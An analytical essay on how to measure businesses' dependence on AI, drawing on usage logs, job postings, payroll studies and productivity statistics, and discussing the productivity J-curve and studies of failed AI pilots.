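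Misclassification also changes the measured shares. If the classifier mislabels one in ten automated conversations and one in ten of the others, a true automation share of 85% is measured as 78%, and a true share of 15% as 22%. Such errors pull every result towards 50%, and a change of classifier could be mistaken for a change in behaviour.

The tasks businesses send through the API may be a better indicator of embedded use than the automation share. Coding and mathematical tasks made up 46% of API traffic in November 2025. Office and administrative tasks, such as processing documents and managing customer records, rose by three percentage points in three months to 13%. API calls come from software that somebody has built or bought, so a growing share of office tasks suggests that firms are putting models into routine processes.

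### Autonomy depends on the product

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic rated from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme) how much Claude decided for itself. Claude Code, its coding agent, scored 0.37 points higher on average than ordinary chat and Cowork, an agent for general office work. Claude Code also scored higher for 26 of 31 types of output.

About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more in Claude Code even when producing the same kind of thing. The median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had a single human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the median chat or Cowork conversation. A gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only conversations with its mid-range Sonnet models, so better models in Claude Code can't explain the whole difference. People who choose an agent may be keener to delegate, but a firm that moves its staff from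 chat to agents will probably delegate more even if their tasks stay the same.

Heavy use can also occur without heavy delegation. Work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the lowest-paid third. In the better-paid group, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. The extra tokens came with more human involvement, so a large token bill at a consulting firm could reflect long exchanges between consultants and the model rather than delegated work.

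### Does AI keep working on Sundays?

Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, used Ramp's records of token use to test whether agents run businesses around the clock. If they did, AI use would hardly drop at weekends. Even use across the week would put Sunday's share of tokens at 14.3%. The actual share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions (6.5%). Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work during working hours.

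Anthropic's logs show the same pattern. Personal use rises from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under half at weekends. Business correspondence peaks between 10 and 11 in the morning. In Claude Code, tasks such as designing back-end systems and debugging APIs become less common at weekends, while games and trading projects become more common.

Stevens' data are more convincing on the level of Sunday use than on its decline. If some tokens are spread evenly over the week and the rest follow card transactions, a Sunday share of 9.8% implies that 42% of use was round-the-clock in late 2025, and 6.3% implies that none was by the following summer. Businesses are unlikely to have switched off that much autonomous work while agents were spreading. It's more plausible that the early data contained many start-ups whose founders worked on Sundays, and that firms with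 ordinary hours joined later.

The 6.3% is still strong evidence against large amounts of unattended work, especially as the heaviest users dominate any count of tokens, but it is weak evidence against delegation. If an engineer gives an agent a task on Monday morning and reads the result at five, all of the agent's tokens fall within working hours. A bot that answers suppliers' questions is little used on Sundays because suppliers send few questions then. The figure is also not evidence for or against dependence, since an office that closes at weekends can still be unable to work on Monday without its software.

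### What the sellers choose to publish

Business adoption had become a key metric for investors as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Anthropic filed an amended registration statement with the SEC on 2 November 2026. OpenAI interprets low use at typical firms as "meaningful room to deepen adoption" and offers customers a benchmark against other firms, which is also a sales pitch. Ramp, by contrast, sells software for controlling AI bills, so it benefits when those bills alarm firms.

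The usage figures that providers publish can be accurate and still be selective. A provider that can choose between total tokens, tokens per active user and growth since February will tend to publish whichever shows the most growth. Results that don't suit the provider, such as the fall in automation that Anthropic reported for Claude.ai, deserve more weight.

OpenAI already has the records for a better measure. It could take the customers it had in January, keep them in the sample even if they stop using the product, and publish the median number of completed tasks per employee each month. Counting tasks would keep longer model outputs from inflating the measure, and counting all employees would stop a handful of programmers from making it look as if the whole firm had changed how it works. Outsiders would still need figures from other AI suppliers for the same firms.

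## What do job postings and reorganised work reveal?

Hiring offers some evidence of whether a firm has arranged its staff around AI, while usage records can show only how much AI it runs. Hiring is also harder to fake than a press release, because few companies would pay an engineer $150,000 a year only to improve their image.

A job posting is weaker evidence of AI use than a hire. A company can add the words "AI-first" to 500 postings by editing one template, and it may fill none of them. A change in what existing staff do all day is better evidence than either, though outsiders can rarely see it.

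### How postings become a measure

The simplest method is a keyword search. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, tracks the share of postings that mention artificial intelligence or any of a set of related terms. The share was 4.2% at the end of 2025. The lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026) put it at 4.9% at the end of February, and the May edition put it at 5.4% at the end of April, up 29% from the end of 2025.

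The share of postings counted as AI jobs depends heavily on the keywords. Lightcast, which collects online postings, counts a posting as an AI job if it mentions at least one skill from Lightcast's own list. A posting for an accountant who should know some machine learning therefore counts the same as one for somebody who will train models full time. According to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings*, the data leave out jobs that employers don't advertise online, and Lightcast updates the list every year. When the list grows, the share can rise without any change in what employers want.

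Economists were using job postings this way before ChatGPT. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022), Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues studied US online vacancies from 2010 onwards. They left out the industries most likely to sell AI to focus on firms that use it. Workplaces whose tasks suited AI advertised more AI jobs and fewer other jobs, but the effect was too small to detect in the employment or wages of whole occupations and industries.

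Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, replaced the fixed keyword list with a score for every skill:

score of a skill = postings that ask for it and for a core AI skill ÷ all postings that ask for it.

The core skills included machine learning and computer vision. If 9,000 of the 10,000 postings that ask for a certain programming library also ask for machine learning, the library scores 0.9. If spreadsheets score 0.005, a job that asks for both the library and spreadsheets averages about 0.45. The economists also applied the scores to résumés to measure the AI staff that firms actually employed. Firms that added more AI staff grew faster, largely through new products.

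Both papers cover a period when a firm that wanted to use AI usually had to build some of it. A firm can now rent a model and never employ anyone who could train one, so a forecaster has to look at the duties listed in a posting. The wordings in this table are invented.

| Wording in the posting | What the employer wants | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "Train and evaluate machine-learning models" | Someone to build AI | The firm develops AI, perhaps to sell it |
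| "Connect language models to our claims system" | Someone to integrate AI | Embedded use, planned or under way |
| "Use AI assistants to draft client reports" | Someone to use AI | Regular use in that job |
| "We are an AI-first company" | Nothing in particular | Announced adoption |

A posting for someone to maintain "the agent that approves refunds" would be better evidence than any of these, because the agent must already exist.

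"AI-first" job postings are common. Axios' *The labor market's surprising bright spot* (2026) cites 2025 Indeed research that found about a quarter of the postings mentioning AI did so for show. If that share still held in April 2026, about 4% of all postings mentioned AI more seriously. Cory Stahle, an economist at Indeed, told Axios that many employers "don't necessarily know what they want to do with AI".

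### Firms that hire people to integrate AI

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to put generative AI to work in the firm's operations. They used a language model to sort the postings, and résumés to track how many junior and senior people each firm employed from 2015 to 2025. The May 2026 revision covers 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms.

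Their method compares changes, not levels. An invented example shows the steps:

| Employment in 2025 (2022 = 100) | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 97 | 110 |
| Other firms | 105 | 106 |
| Difference | −8 | +4 |

The −8 is a difference-in-differences estimate for juniors, meaning the change at adopters minus the change at other firms. Subtracting the +4 for seniors gives the triple difference, −12. This removes the effect of anything that helps or hurts all of a firm's staff equally, such as a lost contract.

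The actual results were similar. In the paper's first version, also cited as Lichtinger and Maasoum (2025), junior employment at adopters fell 7.7% relative to other firms from early 2023, and 12% in the triple difference. If both estimates describe the same firms, senior employment at adopters grew roughly 4% relative to other firms.

The decline came mainly from a 22% cut in junior hiring, and departures contributed little. Headcount falls slowly after such a cut. For example, a firm with 100 juniors might lose 30% of them each year and normally hire 30 replacements. If it hired 22% fewer, it would have 93 juniors after one year and 89 after two, but its hiring records would show the full change within months.

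Adopters had more senior staff than before, so they may have had more people who could do the work without AI. These results therefore don't suggest that adopters had lost that ability. The risk comes later, when the senior staff retire and few people have learned the work under them.

The timing makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. The decline started in the first quarter of 2023, within four months of ChatGPT's release, and few firms could have built a model into their operations by then. Some may have stopped hiring in anticipation. But the firms that later advertised for integrators may also have been the ones that had hired too many juniors in 2021, and correcting that mistake would affect juniors most. The triple difference doesn't remove this possible source of bias.

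The comparison group also contains many AI users. In late 2025, 17% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in some business function, and many of them had presumably never advertised for an integrator. If AI does reduce junior hiring, including these firms among the "other firms" makes the estimated effect too small. The method is better at finding some firms with embedded use than at counting them all.

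### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, without trying to identify adopters. They use records from ADP, a US payroll company, which cover millions of workers up to June 2026. They find no widespread job loss across the economy. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in less exposed ones. They find nothing similar among experienced workers.

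The 19% gap compares employment among exposed young people with employment among the less-exposed young, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the exposed group lost their jobs. If employment in both groups started at 100 and rose to 110 in the less-exposed group, the figure for the exposed group would be 89, a fall of 11%.

The gap has widened steadily since the paper's first version in August 2025. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab posts updates from the same payroll source on its *Canaries dashboard*, so forecasters don't have to wait for the paper's next revision.

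Other economists looked for similar damage in different data and found little. Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the think tank EIG reported in *AI and Jobs* (2025) that unemployment had risen less among workers most exposed to AI than among the least exposed. Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) that the mix of US occupations was changing only a little faster than during earlier waves of technology. Humlum and Vestergaard linked Danish surveys of chatbot use to official records and found effects on pay and hours close to zero (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, 2025).

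Much of this is compatible with the payroll study. If young workers in exposed jobs make up 2% of all employment, a 19% shortfall among them would lower the total by about 0.4%, which would be hard to spot in figures for the whole workforce. All three studies also predate the latest year of data, in which the gap grew.

The dispute about causes is harder to settle. US interest rates started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had expanded when borrowing was cheap stopped recruiting. In 2025, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors addressed this by comparing workers within the same firm at the same time, and the decline among young workers remained. That comparison accounts for shocks to a whole firm, but it doesn't fully account for one that makes a bank postpone its junior software projects while it goes on recruiting branch staff.

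Exposure is also a poor measure of use, as the low actual use among medical secretaries showed. The payroll study is decent evidence that something is happening to young people in certain jobs, but it therefore doesn't reliably show which employers have built AI into their work.

### When hiring misleads

Firms can acquire AI skills without hiring anyone. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of interviews that Anthropic held with its customers, describes quality inspectors at a chemical plant who had never programmed but used Claude to write software that monitors filtration rates. A former airport operations manager built a vehicle-tracking program in the same way. Job postings would not have revealed either case, even though the plant's staff might miss their program on the first day without it.

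Job postings also miss AI that is built into ordinary software. A hotel whose booking system uses AI to set room prices will advertise for a receptionist without mentioning AI.

A drop in hiring is even more ambiguous. At the end of 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, hiring in the United States had slowed to rates last seen between 2010 and 2013, apart from a dip in the pandemic, and it was especially weak in some technology and office jobs, including marketing and human resources. In June 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) still reported total postings 3.7% below their level a year earlier. A marketing department that hired nobody in those months looks like many others, whether or not it uses AI. It helps to compare the department with similar ones elsewhere and to check whether its workload grew, because a team that handles twice the work with the same staff has changed something about how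 it works.

A company's own headcount and job postings don't show cuts to outsourced work. Huxiu reports that nine of the companies Anthropic interviewed had cut outsourcing in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work. A retailer that replaces a call centre in Manila with a bot has probably lost a fallback, because the call centre will have reassigned or dismissed the people who knew the retailer's products.

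### Anthropic's customers

Interviews can supply the reason for a hiring decision, which payroll records lack. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude, ranging from start-ups built on AI to law firms, trucking companies and century-old manufacturers.

*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because their position was eliminated. Most of the reductions in hiring came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from leaving jobs empty after people resigned. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a smaller number of companies said AI had led them to hire more.

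A firm that uses AI to grow without hiring can become dependent on it in a way that layoff counts don't capture. One company in the study cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules. Suppose a firm has ten reviewers who handle 1,000 documents a week, and it expects 3,000. It planned to hire 20 more reviewers, but hires one and gives the rest of the work to an agent. If the agent fails, the eleven reviewers can handle only 1,100 documents a week. The firm loses 63% of its output, and because it laid nobody off, it has no former reviewers to call back.

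A start-up in the study said it would need four times as many employees without AI. If output is proportional to staff, its current team would produce a quarter as much without AI, so D, the share of output lost in an outage, would be 75%. This figure relies on the company's own guess, but it is more useful to a forecaster than a yes to a survey question.

The researchers also classified what the AI was for. Among uses with a clear benefit, Huxiu reports, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% benefited employees directly. According to Faisal, roughly half of the output-raising uses sped up or extended existing work, and the rest improved products and services or created new ones. If a firm loses access to its model, it can try to go back to writing reports by hand if it once did so, but it has no earlier method for a service that has always depended on a model.

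Of about 100 pieces of software that customers had built with AI, 80% automated tasks that people had previously done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets, and 20% replaced other software. If the new software failed, somebody would probably remember how to do the manual tasks, but the company may have cancelled its licence for any software that was replaced.

Anthropic describes three routes by which companies adopted AI, and they leave different traces.

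In *top-down automation*, management picks a process and has AI take it over. Outsiders have some chance of seeing this because management budgets for it, revises the hiring plan and may advertise for integrators. But the project can still stall. Faisal writes that such drives could provoke fears about jobs and surveillance, and resistance from the experts whose knowledge the new process needed. A job posting for an integrator may therefore mark the start of a project that never reaches production.

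*Bottom-up experimentation.* Employees build their own tools, as the inspectors at the chemical plant did, and management may know little about it. One executive found that staff wouldn't say how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. Home-made tools also need upkeep. The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment dashboard with AI but dropped the idea after working out the cost. If nobody works out the cost, a team can come to rely on a program that only its author understands.

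Some companies reorganised jobs around AI, either by giving one person a whole workflow or by moving staff to tasks that had become bottlenecks, such as reviewing code or making sales judgements. Anthropic says the most valuable uses often involved changes like these. Such changes are also the best sign of embedded use in the study, because they take effort and are awkward to reverse. A person who now runs a workflow that used to occupy five specialists can't do all five jobs by hand when the model is down.

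Redesigning work around AI can also protect a firm's ability to do that work without it. At one law firm, AI now writes first drafts of some legal documents, and junior and senior lawyers review them together so that the juniors develop judgement. Another company decided it could manage without junior analysts because executives could use AI to query its databases themselves. Neely objects that juniors learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries. Two such firms could have identical token bills, but after some years only the law firm would have people able to take over the work from AI.

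All of this evidence comes from customers who were still buying Claude when its seller interviewed them, so it leaves out companies that had tried it and given up or had never started. Faisal adds that the researchers chose the sample for range, not to represent the economy, and that the interviews were anonymous. Anonymity probably made it easier to admit to failures, but it didn't change who was interviewed. A forecaster can use the study to learn which forms dependence takes, but its two-thirds figure can't be applied to all US firms that use AI.

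### Anthropic's own staff

A month earlier, Anthropic had published a study of itself, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It reports that by August the AI agents that employees direct interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. The study draws on more data than most organisations could assemble about their own use of AI, and even fewer would publish it. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026) lists the sources as employment records, usage telemetry, output measures, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars, hiring scorecards and 17 interviews.

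The ratio of 6 to 1 does not mean that AI did six-sevenths of the work. An engineer may have six agents each try a different repair for the same fault, then keep only one. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a human. If the six hours included that waiting, agents would have been active for only 1.2 hours per employee hour. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the paper never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

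Even the date when agent hours first exceeded human hours depends on which agents are counted. Wallstreetcn puts it in March, counting both interactive agents and those that run on their own. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), relaying the Guardian, puts it in May, possibly counting only interactive agents.

At Anthropic, juniors fell from 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. *The Missing Junior* (Token Runner, 2026) stresses that these are shares of a fast-growing company. Anthropic tripled in size, and if its technical staff had also tripled, say from 100 to 300, the number of juniors would have doubled from 21 to 42. Even at Anthropic, only about a third of the managers of machine-learning teams and a fifth of software engineering managers said in an internal survey in April that they had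 hired fewer people because of AI.

Changes in people's jobs are stronger evidence that Anthropic has embedded AI in its work. A product design team that used to write short texts for the company's website began having AI write them this spring, and its members moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change department in any month of 2026 than in 2025. The share of interactive Claude sessions that staff spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. This work hardly exists without agents, so a firm that devotes a fifth of its sessions to it has organised itself around them.

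The design team could presumably go back to writing greetings tomorrow. Going back may be harder in software, where the available figures give a wide range for D. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude in 59% of their work and producing 50% more as a result. Without it they would have produced 1 ÷ 1.5, or 67%, of their current output, which makes D 33%. By the autumn of 2026, engineers were committing five times as much code as six months before. If commits measured output and AI explained the whole increase, D would be at least 80%. Neither condition is likely to hold, since an agent can split one change into several commits and the models were not the only thing that changed. The 33% figure relies on self-reports, and Anthropic notes research by METR, a nonprofit, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI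 sped them up.

Both calculations assume that the engineers can still work unaided as well as they used to. In the 2025 survey, more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, so most were still checking and correcting what Claude produced. Some already worried about losing the deeper skills needed to write and criticise code. One said junior colleagues asked them questions less often. Agents now do far more, so the engineers have presumably practised those skills less since then, though nobody has published a test of this.

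Anthropic calls itself a possible "leading indicator" for the economy, but it is extremely unrepresentative. It makes the product, its staff get new models early, and one employee described an "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. It was also about to sell shares when the study came out, and Bot Mutiny reports that researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned its motives and framing. The study is good evidence that an organisation of several thousand people can rebuild its work around agents within about a year, but a furniture maker, for example, has different tasks, far less expertise in AI, and no reason to use a model where a spreadsheet will do.

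## Does weak productivity growth show that AI use is shallow?

If many organisations had rebuilt their work around AI as Anthropic has, output per hour ought to be rising fast. National statistics show no clear jump, so sceptics conclude that most use must be shallow. The executives who told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not changed their firms' sales per employee seem to support this conclusion.

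Robert Solow similarly wrote in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. But by then airlines took reservations by computer and banks kept their accounts on computers, and neither could have operated for long without them. Businesses had come to depend on computers before economists could measure a productivity benefit. So the lack of a visible productivity effect from AI is evidence of shallow use only if deep use would have produced one by now.

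### How large an effect to expect

A rough estimate needs three numbers:

gain in output per hour ≈ u × s × c,

where u is the share of all working hours that AI users work, s is the share of their time that AI saves, and c is the part of the saved time that they turn into output.

US surveys supply the first two. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in a given week in the second quarter of 2026. The survey also asked these users how many more hours the same work would have taken without AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts the total at 2.17% of all hours worked. If AI users work about as many hours as other workers, s is 2.17 ÷ 39.2, or 5.5%, which is a little over two hours in a 40-hour week.

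A separate government survey gives nearly the same result. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of workers had used AI on the job by March 2026 and that 70% of those had used it in the previous week, so u is about 38.5%. The bureau published time savings only as ranges, so the averages in this table are assumptions.

| Time saved last week | Share of users | Assumed average (hours) | Contribution (hours) |
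|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Less than 1 hour | 25% | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 1 to 2 hours | 31% | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| 3 to 4 hours | 15% | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| More than 4 hours | 15% | 6 | 0.90 |
| AI cost them time | 3% | −1 | −0.03 |
| All users | 99% | | 2.0 |

Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, and 5% of 38.5% is 1.9% of all working hours.

The survey's brackets are least accurate for the people whose work has changed most, because the top bracket groups very different savings together. In 2025 Anthropic's engineers reported producing 50% more with Claude, so they would have needed about 20 additional hours a week without it. In this survey they would tick the same box as someone who saves five hours. If the top group saved 20 hours on average instead of six, the total time saved would double to 3.9% of all working hours.

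Of the three numbers, c, the share of saved time that becomes output, is the least certain. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (St. Louis Fed, 2025) uses a standard model of production to convert time savings of 1.4% into a productivity gain of 1.1%. It warns that workers may take the saved time as leisure on the job if their employers don't know about it. For the staff who spent their saved hours walking their dogs, c was close to zero. At the paper's ratio, today's time savings of 2.17% would raise productivity by about 1.7%. If workers turn only half of the saved time into output, the gain would be 1.1%.

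AI can save substantial time where people use it and still add little to national productivity. Workers used generative AI during 6.3% of their hours, and the work they did in those hours would have taken about 34% longer without it. The national gain is small because those hours are few. This gives some support to the sceptics' view that AI use is shallow, but the evidence comes from asking workers how much they use AI, not from productivity statistics.

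### Why a real gain can be invisible

Time savings from AI rose from 1.41% of work hours in late 2024 to 2.17% in the spring of 2026. Even if workers turned every saved minute into output, AI would have added only about half a percentage point to annual productivity growth.

Official growth figures move by far more than this for other reasons. Quartz (2026) reports that growth in output per hour in US businesses outside farming was revised from an annual rate of 0.8% to 0.3% for the first quarter of 2026. In the third quarter the rate was 4.9%, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) had put it at 3.6% a month earlier. Growth over four quarters is steadier, but the bureau revised that too, from 2.1% to 2.4%. That 0.3-point revision is almost as large as the 0.36-point rise in time savings over the latest year of data.

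Suppose that AI raises productivity growth by half a percentage point a year, and that growth typically strays from its trend by one point a year for unrelated reasons. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so an economist would need 16 years of data before the rise was twice as large as its standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance. If workers turned only half of the saved time into output, the rise would be a quarter of a point and would take 64 years to detect, and only an effect much larger than half a point would be clear within a few years.

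### The productivity J-curve

The arithmetic so far assumes that official statistics count everything firms produce. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that the statistics miss some output, and that this omission first hides the benefit of a new technology and later exaggerates it. In slides on the same research, also titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) describes the puzzle behind the work, which sceptics also point to. Machine learning was advancing rapidly, yet productivity growth had slowed in 27 of 32 rich countries after 2004.

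The mechanism has four steps:

1. A firm adopts a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses in most industries, such as electricity or computing. To benefit, it has to redesign processes, train staff and put its data in order.
2. Statisticians count the hours that staff spend on this as an input. They mostly don't count the result, a better-organised firm, as output, because nobody buys it.
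3. Measured productivity therefore lags or falls while this investment is growing.
4. When the investment pays off, sales rise. The statistics then show more output without the earlier investment that made it possible, so they overstate productivity growth.

A hypothetical firm has 100 staff, each of whom produces one unit a year. In the first period, ten of them stop producing and reorganise the firm around AI. In the second, all 100 work in production, and the new methods raise output by 15%.

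| | Before AI | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Unmeasured investment, valued at cost | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Output per worker, investment included | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 28%. Counting the investment, it stays level and then rises by 15%.

Suppose an economy has three such firms in period 1 for every two in period 2. Each group of five sells 3 × 90 + 2 × 115 = 500 units, the same as five firms sold before they used AI, so measured productivity hasn't changed. Yet without their AI, two of the five would lose at least 13% of their output, and the other three are on their way to the same position.

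The hidden investment can be large. For computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that a corrected measure of productivity was 15.9% above the official one by the end of 2017. For AI, the working paper *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) found effects that were "small but growing".

But the J-curve can't explain every weak productivity figure. If the invented firm kept ten people on reorganisation every year, its measured productivity would stay lower, but its growth rate would recover. The statistics understate growth only while unmeasured investment takes up a rising share of work. For a gain of 2.2% to be hidden, US employers would need to have moved about 2.2% of all working hours into reorganising for AI. With roughly 160 million workers, that is the equivalent of 3.5 million people doing nothing else. That seems a lot when only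 a quarter of firms tell the Census Bureau that they use AI, so the J-curve probably hides only part of the gain.

### A test on American factories

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on the whole economy and on listed companies. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used confidential Census Bureau records to look for the same pattern among ordinary manufacturers.

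In a survey covering 2021, plant managers reported on their use of AI in six functions, such as quality control and equipment maintenance, and on the technologies they used, such as machine vision. The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use. They then compared plants' total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour, capital and other inputs combined. A second dataset followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, which let the researchers compare each firm with itself over time.

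Both datasets link AI use to lower productivity at first. In 2021, plants that scored one standard deviation higher on the index were 1.33% less productive than similar plants, after adjustments for size, management, staff education and other digital tools. Within firms, the same increase in AI use between 2012 and 2017 was associated with a productivity loss of about 2%.

A third estimate, a productivity loss of roughly 44%, is much larger and easy to misuse. To separate cause from correlation, McElheran and colleagues relied on plants being more likely to adopt AI if their managers didn't report a lack of AI expertise. The estimate therefore applies to plants whose decision depended on expertise, about 3% of the sample. These plants had less of their information in digital form than the average plant. The method also assumes that having AI expertise affects productivity only through AI,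 which nobody can prove. The 1–2% figures are the better guide to a typical plant.

Many firms recovered. Those that used AI by 2017 and were still operating in 2021 had grown faster than others in employment, sales and output per worker. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8% employment growth over four years, while the whole sector shrank by 1.5%. Younger businesses recovered best, especially those expanding into new markets. The comparison excludes firms that closed, so the average adopter did worse than these results suggest.

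Productivity fell most at older plants. Many of them gave up management routines that had worked well, such as having shop-floor staff review performance figures and making sure everyone knew the production targets. The researchers attribute roughly half of the older plants' loss to this. A plant that abandons its old routines for an AI system also has less to fall back on, so its dependence rises as its productivity falls. It would be wrong to read that fall as a sign of shallow use.

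These losses were also real, not just gaps in the accounts. The plants using AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people, which supports the view that disruptive adjustment causes the lag. But these plants used older AI designed for factory floors, and an office that gives its staff a chatbot doesn't have to rearrange a production line. Productivity may follow a curve of the same shape with language models, but there's little reason to expect the same depth or timing.

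### Danish pay records

The best evidence so far on how chatbots have affected pay and hours comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots should matter most, including software developers, office clerks, journalists and teachers. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024.

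The economists compared how pay and hours changed for users and non-users after ChatGPT's release. The estimated differences were close to zero, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. The result holds for people who use chatbots daily and for people who say chatbots save them a lot of time. Workplaces that encourage chatbot use didn't hire or dismiss staff differently from other workplaces, even early-career staff. Young people's employment in exposed occupations did fall in Denmark, as in the US payroll data, but firms that had adopted AI didn't account for the fall.

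Danish workers reported substantial use of AI chatbots. Where employers encouraged use, bought a corporate chatbot and provided training, 93% of workers had used an AI chatbot at work, and 28% used one every day. In those workplaces, 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Between 17% and 18% of users at workplaces with some AI initiative said they had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI.

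Of all users, 85% said they moved the time they saved with AI to other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. But those other tasks did not always add output. About 35% of the new AI-related work consisted of checking AI's output or handling ethics and compliance, and many teachers reported spending time detecting homework that AI had written. If AI saves teachers an hour of preparation but they spend an hour detecting AI-written homework, the school has reorganised its work without becoming more productive.

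Pay is also an imprecise measure of productivity. In an earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saving at 3%. If employers had passed on a third of that in wages, pay would have risen by 1%, which is too small for the 2026 estimates to rule out. The economists had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not test whether output rose.

The study does establish that Danish employers had not used ChatGPT to shrink their workforce two years after its release, so their fallback was probably still mostly intact. However, the records end before agents came into wide use.

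Users were somewhat more likely than non-users to have moved to a new occupation, often in IT support or office work. In the pay records, the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few people moved to raise the average.

### Profits and failed pilots

Company profits seem to be a more direct test, and at first they appear to support the sceptics. Benaich summarises a 2026 survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries by the consulting firm McKinsey. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, but only 37% attributed any increase in operating profit to it. McKinsey's report, *The state of AI in 2026*, describes the 37% figure as unchanged.

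Benaich points out that a respondent's attribution of profit to AI doesn't establish what profit would have been without it. Even a perfect measurement of AI's effect on profit would be weak evidence of how deeply a firm depends on it, because competition can pass the whole gain to customers. Suppose two rival translation agencies both use AI to halve their costs, then undercut each other until their margins are back where they started. Neither has gained any profit, but if only one of them lost its AI, it would have to charge twice as much as its rival and might close within months.

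The claim that 95% of generative AI projects fail has spread more widely than McKinsey's figure. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, which Challapally and colleagues published in 2025 for Project NANDA, a group at MIT that develops infrastructure for AI agents. They reviewed more than 300 public AI initiatives, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences. They concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return.

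The 95% in this claim covers only custom or task-specific AI tools. About 60% of organisations had considered such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into use successfully. The 95% therefore includes the roughly 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, a quarter succeeded. In the same report, about 40% of all organisations had successfully put general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT into use.

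Critics also object to how the report defines success. A tool counted as a success only if users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that saved an hour a week, or whose benefits nobody tracked, counted as a failure. People at conferences are also not a random sample of managers. NANDA has an interest in the finding too, because the report proposes AI that can learn and remember as the remedy, which is close to what the group works on.

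The 5% figure is still somewhat useful for forecasting dependence, because it suggests that few of these organisations had embedded a purpose-built tool in their work by the first half of 2025. It doesn't support the claim that the other 95% got nothing from AI, and it is too old to describe late 2026.

### Is AI already visible in US productivity?

US productivity growth is no longer weak, so the sceptics' premise has become doubtful. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

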